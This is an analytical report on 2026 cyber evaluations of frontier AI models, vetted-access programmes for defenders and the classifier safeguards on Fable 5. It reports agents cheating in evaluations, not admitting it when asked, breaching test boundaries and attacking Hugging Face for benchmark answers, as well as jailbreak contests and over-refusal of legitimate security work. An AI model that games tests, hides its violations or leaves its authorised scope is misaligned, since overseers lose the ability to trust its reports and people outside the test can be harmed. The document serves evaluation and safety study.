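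Cutting off the internet does not fully solve this, because the solutions may be in the model's training data. Testers can write new tasks and keep them private, or build tasks from flaws too recent to be in that data. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the public version of ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing, but 39.0% on a version that OpenAI rebuilt from the previous three months' vulnerabilities, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Memorization may not explain the whole gap, because the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit.

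### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

Even a fresh and difficult challenge tests one skill at a time. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explained that the institute first adapted public challenges but found them unrealistic, too simple, and poor at representing real defenders' monitoring. Irregular, a company that tests models for cyber abilities, adds in *CyScenarioBench* that models often do well on separate tasks but fail when they have to put them in order or recover from their own mistakes. Irregular concludes that single-task tests understate the risk. The opposite conclusion seems more natural, since a test that misses such failures makes a model look more dangerous than it is.

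AISI's first two published ranges address this by requiring a long chain of steps. The Last Ones, the 32-step takeover that Mythos Preview was the first to complete, runs from first looking around a small company's network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network and explicit instructions to attack it, and can use up to 100 million tokens. Full success means completing all 32 steps, but AISI also records how far each attempt got, which made the range useful before any model could finish it.

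In April 2026, Mythos Preview finished in three of its ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. GPT-5.5 then became the second model to finish, in two of ten attempts. AISI later gave that figure as three of ten.

An attacker who can start again after a failure needs only one success. If each attempt has a three in ten chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. This assumes that nobody notices the failed attempts, which is true on the range but may not be true at a company.

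Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system, the kind that runs physical machinery. Mythos Preview failed all its attempts in April. AISI interpreted this cautiously because the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the simulation, so the test provided almost no evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

AISI then received a newer checkpoint, also named Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. With so few attempts, some of the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be luck, but the rise from zero to three on Cooling Tower is harder to attribute to luck. A developer that tests one checkpoint and releases a later one may therefore be relying on a result that no longer holds.

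The token budget also affects which agents pass, and recent models gained the most from extra tokens. An agent that fails with 10 million tokens may pass with 100 million, and a criminal group could choose the larger budget.

### Zero Energy

AISI did not plant a route to the goal in its next published range, Zero Energy. Planted routes had been the most artificial feature of its earlier ranges, including The Last Ones. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the aim as finding out whether models can discover and exploit a path by themselves in a network whose design security experts have reviewed.

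The range represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the architecture, according to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. The range has three separate groups of accounts and machines, one each for the corporate side, network management, and research. Administrators use a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and protective software runs on the machines. The agents started on a computer connected to the network, with no login details. Their goal was administrative control of the research group's Windows systems, which they had to prove by obtaining a stored form of the main administrator's password. AISI gave them this objective and no hints.

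GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it finished, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, never succeeded. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, while the median GPT-6 Astra run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the headline figures of 5 hours 18 minutes and $50 come from the single best run.

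The agents' methods also surprised AISI. The agents formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior in its earlier ranges, where a model could make a lot of progress by applying known techniques in the right order.

A misconfiguration gave the agents more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so they could skip breaking into the company's outer machines. AISI describes the effective starting point as assumed compromise, meaning that an intruder already has a foothold. The agents still had to defeat the inner protections without any login details, so the result is still valid for that stage. But the test provides no evidence that they could have broken in from outside. The Last Ones doesn't either, since it begins after the intruder has network access. In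 the next version, AISI plans to test the two stages separately, with one starting point outside the network and one inside.

AISI concluded that the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating, in particular the condition that a model can carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. That conclusion depends on what counts as "hardened", which OpenAI's framework does not define. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the same model could consistently exploit serious vulnerabilities across a range of targets, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The two findings are compatible if Irregular's fully hardened targets were tougher than AISI's network, but a company could cite Irregular's finding to justify staying below the Critical threshold or AISI's to justify a more cautious rating.

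### Alarms that nobody answers

No one responds to alarms in AISI's ranges, so an agent can try ten noisy routes one after another. On a well-run network, a careful intruder would have to choose one, because an alarm can lead somebody to disconnect a machine, change the passwords and end the attack. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, an improvement on The Last Ones, but it had no security team or AI system responding to incidents.

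How much this matters depends on how easily the agents can be detected, and evidence from 2026 suggests that they were worse at hiding than at breaking in. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that in March, before Mythos Preview, the NCSC considered attacks by AI models noisy and fairly easy to detect. Irregular's results for GPT-6 Astra are more recent and provide stronger evidence. On individual tasks, the model scored 100% in both simulated network attacks and vulnerability research and exploitation, up from 94% and 85% respectively for GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks about evading detection, it scored 52%, compared with 51% for its predecessor.

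*AgentCyberRange* (2026), from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, tested agents against defensive software. Its benchmark, published in June, combines real web applications with simulated company networks, so it also covers the initial break-in that AISI's ranges skip. The agents completed a fair proportion of the tasks and sometimes adapted their attack code to get past a machine's defences. They also left warning signals, missed less obvious ways in, struggled with long chains of steps, and varied a lot between runs. The later Astra models would presumably do better in most of these areas.

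None of these tests included people trying to stop the agents. An alert helps only if somebody reads it in time, and many organisations have nobody watching at night. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that evaluations should include active defenders, because capture-the-flag challenges are close to saturation and ranges of passive, vulnerable machines may soon be too. AISI said in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response, but eight months later its hardest published range still lacked real-time incident response.

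### Where a range is easier or harder than a company

Zero Energy also differs from a real company in two ways that made the agents' job easier. AISI had to turn off one set of built-in Windows protections because they worked badly with the software that simulated the machines, and the systems lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The goal was also narrow. Obtaining an administrator's credentials is a large step towards stealing research or shutting down a company, but the agents did neither, and nobody tested whether they could have kept their access for a week.

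On the other hand, the network was small and tidy. It had no cloud services, forgotten old servers or employees who might click on a bad link, all of which give an intruder more to search through but also more opportunities. RAND saw one AI model use progress that another had made on the same target, which saved time and money. A freshly built range lacks the similar help that an intruder would get from the remains of an earlier break-in on a real network.

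AISI also kept the internet off throughout, whereas in its July tests it had allowed access and agents acted on real systems. Keeping it off is safer but removes something real attackers have. The agents might also have done better with more elaborate supporting software, a larger budget or a person steering them, and AISI did not measure how much they could help a human attacker. For these reasons, AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling". This is right about the model's general ability but not about its success rate, which could easily be far below 12 out of 12 against a defended company.

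The $168 covers only use of the model. A real attacker would also need a foothold, equipment that cannot be traced to them, and a way around the developer's safeguards. In the test, AISI supplied the foothold and equipment and switched off the safeguards. Even so, at that price, money would hardly limit an attacker who had the rest.

Comparisons with real systems are still rare. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* warns that evaluation in synthetic environments gives only a limited understanding of real use, and that a high benchmark score does not necessarily carry over. But the skills do carry over at least sometimes. AISI reported that in one real staging environment, a model found a chain of five steps, similar to those in the ranges, for under £150 in tokens.

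### Rule-breaking during the tests

A test score is also valid only if the agent did the task it was given. On 21 July 2026 AISI published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of how often agents cheat. It defines cheating as an action outside the scope of the task, or against its explicit rules, that takes a shortcut the test was not supposed to allow. The term does not imply an intention to deceive. All five models in the study tried to cheat without being prompted to.

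AISI ran each model 475 times, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026), which would fit five attempts at each of its 95 tasks. An automated monitor read the full record of reasoning and actions in every run. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the cheating rates, and the table lists them beside the expert-level scores from AISI's evaluation of GPT-5.5.

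| Model | Expert-level tasks solved | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not in that comparison | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% | 7.8% |

More capable models did not cheat more often. The two strongest in the comparison, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, each cheated less often than a weaker model from the same company. AISI thinks that how a developer trains its models substantially affects how often they cheat, which is mildly encouraging because developers can change their training. The rates are lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts.

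A cheating attempt inflates a score only if it succeeds and nobody notices. If every attempt the monitor flagged in Mythos Preview's runs had succeeded unnoticed, and the model would have failed all of those runs without cheating, its score across the whole set would be 7.8 percentage points too high. The error could be larger on the hardest tasks if models cheat more when they are stuck. AISI reads the transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and to its knowledge those results include no successful cheating. However, according to AISI, cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

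Checking takes time that evaluators may not have before a release, and the quicker methods are unreliable. When AISI later asked the models whether they had done anything prohibited, they did not consistently admit it and described the action as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was not much more reliable. Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for the relevant action in 87% of cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the violation in 40% of cases. Sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

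Cheating can also cause security incidents. One task in AISI's tests was impossible because staff had misconfigured it. The model kept trying until it acted outside AISI's systems and set off a security alert. It did no damage, but AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against less well-built infrastructure. OpenAI's agents went further that month, when they attacked Hugging Face in search of a benchmark's solution. The faulty AISI task made success impossible, while the later error in Zero Energy made it easier, which shows that setup mistakes can lower or raise a score.

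### Rules that rely on a failed test

A developer can add protections once a model passes these tests, or argue that lighter protections are enough because the model fails them. The second use requires a test that dangerous models pass and safer models fail, and developers are running out of such tests.

About a year passed between the first solutions to expert-level challenges and the point where the two best models performed almost equally on them. A single model had solved both The Last Ones and Cooling Tower within a checkpoint of each other. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and the Astra models solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). In February, AISI had estimated that the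 length of task models can handle doubles in slightly less than five months, so a range that is just out of their reach when work on it starts is likely to be within reach when it opens.

Zero Energy sharply separated GPT-5.6 Sol from the Astra models, but it gave no warning in between, because one model failed every time and the next succeeded every time. Sol's failure also does not prove that it lacked the ability. AISI notes that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting, so a release rule that treated the failure as proof would be safe only if attackers tried no harder than the testers did. Cooling Tower shows the problem more clearly, since anyone who concluded from the April result that Mythos Preview could not attack industrial systems would have been wrong by the next checkpoint.

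A model's failure on a test can still support its release if the testers tried hard to get the model to pass, the model fell well short, and the result applies to the exact version being released and expires after a few months. OpenAI's best models no longer fail any range for which AISI has published their results. The developer can therefore no longer argue that these models are too weak to take over a network, and must rely on the safeguards and the models' behaviour to justify release.

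## Access for vetted defenders on live systems, from early trials to the tiers of October 2026

Researchers tried agents on live systems under close supervision before any developer made restricted live access a stage of release. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared ten paid security professionals with several AI agents on a large university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. In the researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, a supervising language model assigns work to sub-agents, and a separate component checks each finding before submitting it.

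The rules limited both people and agents to 12 listed parts of the network. Contact with any other system, including the university's cloud providers, was out of scope, and the researchers banned phishing and anything likely to interrupt a service. A member of the team watched every session live while someone from the IT department watched the network's logs. The team member could stop an agent by ending the program, shutting down its machine or cutting the machine's network connection. No agent went outside the permitted scope.

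The better of two ARTEMIS configurations ranked second overall, behind one professional and ahead of the other nine. Nine of its 11 findings were valid. It would have ranked third by number of valid findings alone, but the scoring gave between one and eight points for severity and added points for technical difficulty. The other configuration, which ran entirely on GPT-5, also submitted 11 findings, but only six were valid, and it beat half of the professionals. Lin and colleagues highlight a cost of $18 an hour, against about $60 for a professional, but that was for the weaker configuration, and the better one cost $59 an hour.

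Seven of ARTEMIS's 22 reports across both configurations were false alarms, compared with two of the professionals' 71. ARTEMIS once reported that it had logged in with a default password when the server had sent it back to the login page, which a person would have seen at a glance. It also missed a serious flaw that eight of the ten professionals found, because it struggled with graphical interfaces. But it broke into an old server that the professionals gave up on when their browsers would not load the page.

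The trial is good evidence that a closely watched agent can do useful work on a live network without breaking anything, but weak evidence about unwatched agents. Only five of the main agent runs got as far as reporting findings. If an agent had a one in ten chance of straying on each run, there would still be a 59% chance that none of the five strayed. The IT staff also knew about the test and approved flagged actions that they would normally have blocked. Trained refusals were no substitute for the observers, since ARTEMIS never refused, even though it ran on the same underlying model as Claude Code, which refused the whole task.

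AISI ran its own trial on a safer target, a staging copy of its research platform with the same defences as the real one but no users or real data. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes two weeks in which staff used several models to look for faults in the copy. The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's work.

Asking a coding agent to review the source code took almost no setup and produced the most reports labelled high or critical, but it also took the most human time. Many of the reported faults were deliberate choices or were already handled elsewhere in the code, and only engineers who knew the platform well could tell. The results were clearer when an agent probed the environment by itself, or when a researcher approved each of its actions. Both methods uncovered the fault behind the five-step attack that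 one model found for under £150, and AISI fixed it. Tokens for the whole project cost less than £1,000.

AISI also found that a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, although a more advanced one flagged some of it as abnormal. A company that puts an agent on its network with only basic alerting could easily fail to notice the agent going somewhere it shouldn't.

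### Restricted access becomes a stage of release

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, together with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The rating was a precaution. According to Fortune (2026), the company said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate attacks.

OpenAI pointed out that a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code" reads the same whether the code belongs to the person asking or to a future victim, so the company checked who was asking. Individuals could go through an automatic identity check, and researchers who wanted a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only programme. All users were still barred from stealing data, making or spreading malware, and testing without permission. In April, OpenAI began expanding the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams and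 added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses less security work, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*.

Anthropic started with a much shorter list for Claude Mythos Preview. On 7 April it opened Project Glasswing to give the model to organisations that look after widely used software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 12 members, including Anthropic itself, Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations also got access. Members could search their own code and open-source code for flaws, examine compiled programs and run penetration tests. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits, after which members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

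In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, many in sectors that the original group had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare. It chose them largely by how many people depend on them. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new organisations had to meet security requirements before using the model. Anthropic wrote in the same announcement that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough to offer such a model to everyone, and it released Fable 5 to the public a week later.

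From April, Anthropic offered a separate route, the Cyber Verification Program, to security staff who could manage with its less capable Opus and Sonnet models. The program was free, but participants had to let Anthropic retain their data. Cycode, a software security company that joined, explains that verification unblocks work that both attackers and defenders do, such as exploiting a vulnerability, but that Anthropic never unblocks work with little or no defensive use, such as writing ransomware.

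Both companies also began serving defenders who have no direct access to the models. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argued that risk is highest when users can steer the model directly. A customer who receives only a suggested patch cannot ask for an exploit. Anthropic therefore began building Mythos 5 into its own code scanner and into other companies' security products. Eleven days earlier, OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) had announced a similar arrangement, in which consultancies and security vendors such as Accenture, IBM and Cisco use the models on a client's behalf without giving the client access to them.

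### One task at three levels of access

In May, OpenAI published an example of how GPT-5.5 behaves at different levels of access. The user cites a published vulnerability in a popular tool for building websites and asks for a working demonstration. On an ordinary account, a classifier flags the request, or the model declines and offers something safer, such as a scanner that detects affected versions. On an account with Trusted Access, the model writes the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on.

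The user then asks for a test of the exploit against a live web address. Trusted Access does not cover this, so GPT-5.5 instead offers to help check the user's own systems without attacking them. GPT-5.5-Cyber complies, prepares the attack on the address, and reports that the exploit worked on a local test server.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse fewer requests than GPT-5.5, not to be much more skilled. The request in the example gives only an address, without the owner's name or proof of the owner's consent. The model's answer depends on the account's level of access, and OpenAI relies on its earlier vetting of the user and on monitoring to make sure the target is legitimate.

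A developer can loosen safeguards by switching off the classifiers for a single account or by training the model further to remove its trained refusals. Since August, OpenAI has offered a tier for each method under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue removes the classifiers that screen cybersecurity requests to OpenAI's general models, and Daybreak Red gives access to models specially trained for security work.

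OpenAI measured the difference with a set of advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together or getting around a login. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them on an ordinary account and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which comes with Red, completed 95.0%. Blue therefore gives almost no extra help with attacks. Its value is in allowing everyday defensive work that the classifiers would otherwise block by mistake, but the announcement gives no comparable figure for that work.

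The remaining parts of a tier, data retention and account security, apply after approval. Retained data lets the developer investigate suspicious sessions, including those of vetted customers who turn out to be dishonest. Account security matters because anyone who steals a vetted user's login gets that user's permissions. Fake login pages can easily capture ordinary passwords and texted codes, so both companies have moved towards phishing-resistant methods, such as a physical key that works only with the genuine site.

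### Anthropic's three tiers

On 6 October, Anthropic merged its two schemes into one programme with three tiers, all including the Mythos models, according to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Glasswing's members move to the top tier. The table gives the terms from the support page for Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. A red team plays the attacker to test an organisation's defences, a bug bounty hunter looks for flaws for rewards, and an access key is a code that lets a customer's software log in to the model.

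| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, detection of attacks, checking and ranking of vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, imitation of real attackers, development of exploits and offensive tools | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who qualifies | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, bug bounty hunters, individual researchers | Penetration testing firms, in-house and government red teams; no individuals | Teams that test systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers; no individuals |
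| Evidence | Identity or business verification, description of the work | Proof of standing, such as an accreditation or a recent credit for a published vulnerability; in-house and government teams also confirm that someone with authority approves each test | Proof of authority to test such systems, and details of work that Red Team Access does not allow |
| Approved users | No default limit; an individual's access covers only that person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
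| Security controls | Multi-factor login, access keys replaced at least weekly; from 15 December 2026, phishing-resistant login and no long-lived keys | Phishing-resistant login, access keys replaced at least weekly, company accounts and devices, controls on outgoing network traffic, background checks | As for Red Team Access, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
| US government's part | None stated | None stated | Reviews every application together with Anthropic |
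| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand | None |
| Banned | Mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which make a service unavailable), physical damage, extortion, election interference, any request with stated malicious intent | Same | Same |

Anthropic warns approved users that they will still run into refusals and blocks, even for work their tier allows. Its safeguards in other fields, such as biology, also stay on. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) therefore overstates what customers get when it describes the arrangement as closer monitoring in exchange for models without their filters.

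Organisations must accept monitoring in exchange for access. Anthropic retains data from everyone in the programme unless the organisation already has an exemption, and by default its staff must be able to review automated safety flags. Amazon's Bedrock platform doesn't yet support that review, so most Bedrock customers cannot join. Anthropic also enforces the caps on users. If an organisation using the Claude Console exceeds its cap, all of its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit.

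Security firms need separate approval to use the models for clients. They can apply to offer a service in which their own staff run the model and pass on only reviewed results. A product that lets customers prompt the model is not yet eligible in any tier.

The American government has a role in Specialized Access, but the published terms don't specify which agency takes part or whether it can veto an applicant. A European grid operator that wanted to join would still have to let a foreign government review who tests its most sensitive systems. However, Anthropic points out that Defense Access suits most infrastructure operators, since few of them need to attack their own control systems.

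### Defense Access and Daybreak Blue

OpenAI's Daybreak Blue is the nearest equivalent to Anthropic's Defense Access. Both accept individuals and organisations and cover defensive work such as malware analysis and incident response, and each company recommends its own as the starting point for most defenders. OpenAI has required a hardware security key on every individual Daybreak account since 1 September, while Defense Access will accept weaker forms of multi-factor login until 15 December.

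The companies disagree most about individuals who do offensive work. OpenAI accepts approved individuals into Red as well as Blue, whereas Anthropic keeps them in its lowest tier. OpenAI's choice helps experienced freelancers, but the only safeguards on a model that completes 95% of advanced attack requests may then be one person's honesty and the security of their laptop. Anthropic asks more of organisations, including background checks and control over staff devices, which a freelancer has nobody to carry out.

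Anthropic's lowest tier offers more capability because it includes Mythos models. OpenAI has been more cautious with its strongest model. When it announced Astra's release, it limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. Since 5 November, OpenAI has also had a specialised successor, GPT-6 Cyber, which defenders can apply to use through Daybreak.

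### Checking the customer and checking the agent

Most of the evidence these programmes collect is about the customer. A passport and a live photograph are good evidence of a person's identity, and an accreditation is decent evidence that a firm does penetration testing. The evidence that a customer has permission to run a particular test is weaker. Anthropic asks in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance, but it does not verify their answers or applicants' statements about their security controls.

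The application includes almost no requirements about how the agent will behave once it starts. The closest is the requirement for controls on outgoing traffic, which can stop an agent from reaching systems outside the test. In its August announcement, OpenAI advises customers, as best practice, to run agents in isolation, define which systems they may touch and monitor what they do. For the ARTEMIS team, however, a defined scope, a live observer and the means to stop an agent were conditions of running the experiment.

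OpenAI now tries to build some of that restraint into the model. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduces a model trained to find and confirm exploitable vulnerabilities "while staying within the scope that researchers set". Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, describes it as a version of Astra. This training does not prove that the model will stay in scope on live systems, and Astra's clean record with decoy targets came from a simulation. Proof would require data from live systems, such as the number of out-of-scope actions per thousand sessions. Both companies keep records from which they could calculate this figure, but neither OpenAI's August announcement nor Anthropic's programme terms include it.

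OpenAI and Anthropic have offered counts of flaws and statements from satisfied partners. The technology chief of the security firm SpecterOps said that GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had not resolved after weeks of occasional effort. His or her claim is believable and useful to a firm deciding whether to apply. But OpenAI chose the partners who got early access, and a partner's success in finding flaws doesn't show how often an agent acted on something it wasn't authorized to touch.

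### Access through a contractor

Unauthorized users gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. They were a small group who talked in a private Discord channel, and they got in through an outside contractor's environment, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used the model continuously, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when the story broke about two weeks after the announcement. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems.

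The group came in through one of Anthropic's own suppliers, so better vetting of Glasswing's members would not have prevented this. Nor would the customer requirements that Anthropic introduced in October, which oblige a penetration testing firm to run background checks on its staff but do not cover Anthropic's contractors. The episode apparently did no harm, but only because the people involved did not want to do any. Nobody had stopped them in two weeks, so the monitoring at that point was also a weak safeguard.

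Many more people have access now than then. If each of Glasswing's roughly 200 members fills its 25 places, about 5,000 people will have the least restricted version of Anthropic's models. Suppose each person independently has a one in 10,000 chance per year of leaking access, through carelessness or otherwise. The probability of at least one leak in a year is then 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 39%. The one in 10,000 figure is invented, but a programme of this size will probably have some leaks, and its security will depend heavily on how quickly they are detected.

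### Who was left out

Choosing members by how many people depend on them makes sense if the aim is to prevent the largest disasters, but it also favours organisations that already have good security teams. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* warned that poorly funded schools, hospitals and utilities would stay exposed, and that European governments were asking why a private American company should make decisions so important to their security. It also reported that the US administration was resisting a plan to add 70 more organisations. Anthropic's June expansion added about twice that many, including healthcare and water companies.

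Organisations spent two months lobbying for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Axios argued that the two developers now help to decide which security companies can compete, and that selective access lets them make money from models they consider too dangerous to sell to everyone. The partner programmes strengthen this complaint. Although a small town's water company can benefit from a model that its security consultant uses, a small consultancy that competes with Accenture gains nothing from Accenture's access.

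Independent researchers complained mostly about refusals. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* (2026), a red teamer described running into Anthropic's new safeguards in April during ordinary research, while Anthropic was giving Mythos to companies it had selected. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that by August many defenders were meeting high refusal rates from all the leading models. Even vetted users had this problem, because GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to be permissive, completed only 57.3% of the company's advanced requests.

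OpenAI answered those researchers by pointing to GPT-5.6-Cyber's much higher completion rate. It also conceded that its limits on Astra will stop some legitimate defensive work. Anthropic opened Defense Access to individuals, and in August it set up a $35 million fund of credits for securing open-source software. On 8 October, Anthropic (2026) added free regular scans for open-source projects and a programme that sends engineers to help the defenders of power grids, water systems and transport networks.

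These replies help people who defend systems more than people who test them for a living. A penetration tester who works alone must register a business to get Red Team Access from Anthropic. The business must have, in its own name, an accreditation, a recent credit for a published vulnerability or something similar. Without any of these, it must be at least a year old and employ at least two certified testers, which excludes a one-person firm.

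Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Of its three tiers, only Defense Access could grow that large, because it has no default limit on users and Anthropic aims to approve applicants within two days. It also has the lightest checks of the three. Its members use the same Mythos models as members of the other tiers, but with more of the safeguards on.

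## General release behind filters, the recall of Fable 5 and government review, June to August 2026

Identity checks can work for thousands of defenders, but not for the hundreds of millions of people who use a commercial model. A general release therefore needs safeguards that don't depend on who the user is. Anthropic released its most capable model with such safeguards on 9 June 2026. Three days later, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw the model for all users.

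### One model in two forms

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ only in their safeguards. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to collect answers to train a competing model, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 takes over and Anthropic notifies the user.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes a cyber filter with two parts. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model. That model decides whether to block the conversation, using the probe's result as one input. Anthropic trained the language model on harmful exchanges and on attacks generated by its own automated testers, with extra weight on long agentic tasks because those would allow abuse on a large scale.

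In a test of exploit writing, the filter flagged 407 of 410 attempts, on average after 27 turns. An agent that needs hundreds of turns to finish an exploit gains little from the first 27, but a user who wants only a hint about where a flaw lies might already have it by then.

Anthropic's compliance framework did not require a filter this strict. The company placed Mythos 5 in the lower of the framework's two cyber tiers, which covers models that help with known attack techniques but still depend on people to complete large operations. The upper tier is for models that run whole operations alone and develop new offensive methods. An early checkpoint of Mythos 5 had completed The Last Ones, an AISI cyber range, in six of ten attempts. That network was small and weakly defended, so the lower tier can be justified, but Anthropic still added the stronger safeguards because of the model's test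 scores.

### The safety margin

A filter that blocks only clearly harmful requests will miss some harmful ones, because attackers disguise what they want. Anthropic therefore blocks ambiguous requests too, such as a search for vulnerabilities that could help either attackers or defenders. It also blocks some requests that it believes are probably harmless, a group it calls the safety margin.

The margin allows for mistakes. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that many jailbreaks are narrow and get a user only slightly past the point where blocking starts. If blocking starts with requests that are still well within what is harmless, getting slightly past that point yields only harmless or ambiguous material, and dangerous requests stay blocked. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

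In July, Anthropic published a longer description of what the filter should stop.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5 should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, moving stolen data out of a network | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to known defenders |
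| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as part of the safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, responding to incidents | Allow; any block is probably a false alarm |

The boundary between the two middle categories is hard for a classifier to apply because it depends on whether other models could find a given vulnerability, which the request doesn't show. The boundary also moves each time a competitor releases a better model.

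Early data showed the classifiers triggering in fewer than 5% of sessions. Most of those sessions were probably harmless. If the classifiers triggered in 5% of all sessions, and caught every harmful session at a rate of one in 1,000, 98% of the triggered sessions would be harmless. The one-in-1,000 figure is invented, but a lower figure would make the share of false alarms larger.

When the filters flagged a harmless request, most users got an answer from Opus 4.8, a slightly weaker model. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the safeguards overeager but argued that users were wrong to compare Fable 5 with an unfiltered Mythos. Nobody was going to offer that to the public, so the practical alternative was to get Opus 4.8 every time instead of in 5% of cases.

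That argument works for a programmer who occasionally sets off the filter, but not for a penetration tester, whose ordinary work is on the blocked list. Anthropic said Fable 5 performed almost identically to Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, so security professionals outside Glasswing gained almost nothing from the launch. Anthropic advised them to apply for fewer restrictions on Opus 4.8. Business customers also had to let Anthropic store all their traffic with the new models for 30 days, so that it could investigate new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests.

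### What the testing before launch left open

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic said that it, the US government, AISI and several private firms had together spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. The company did not expect the safeguards to hold forever. Its system card set the goal of withstanding several days of continuous attack by top experts, and Anthropic planned to repair whatever they broke.

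Much of the testing used a model other than Fable 5. The figure of 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak comes from a public contest in which people attacked Opus 4.8 behind a similar filter. Anthropic estimated the hours from roughly 100,000 attempts, which works out to 36 seconds per attempt. The contestants found two jailbreaks, each of which worked on a single, fairly simple task.

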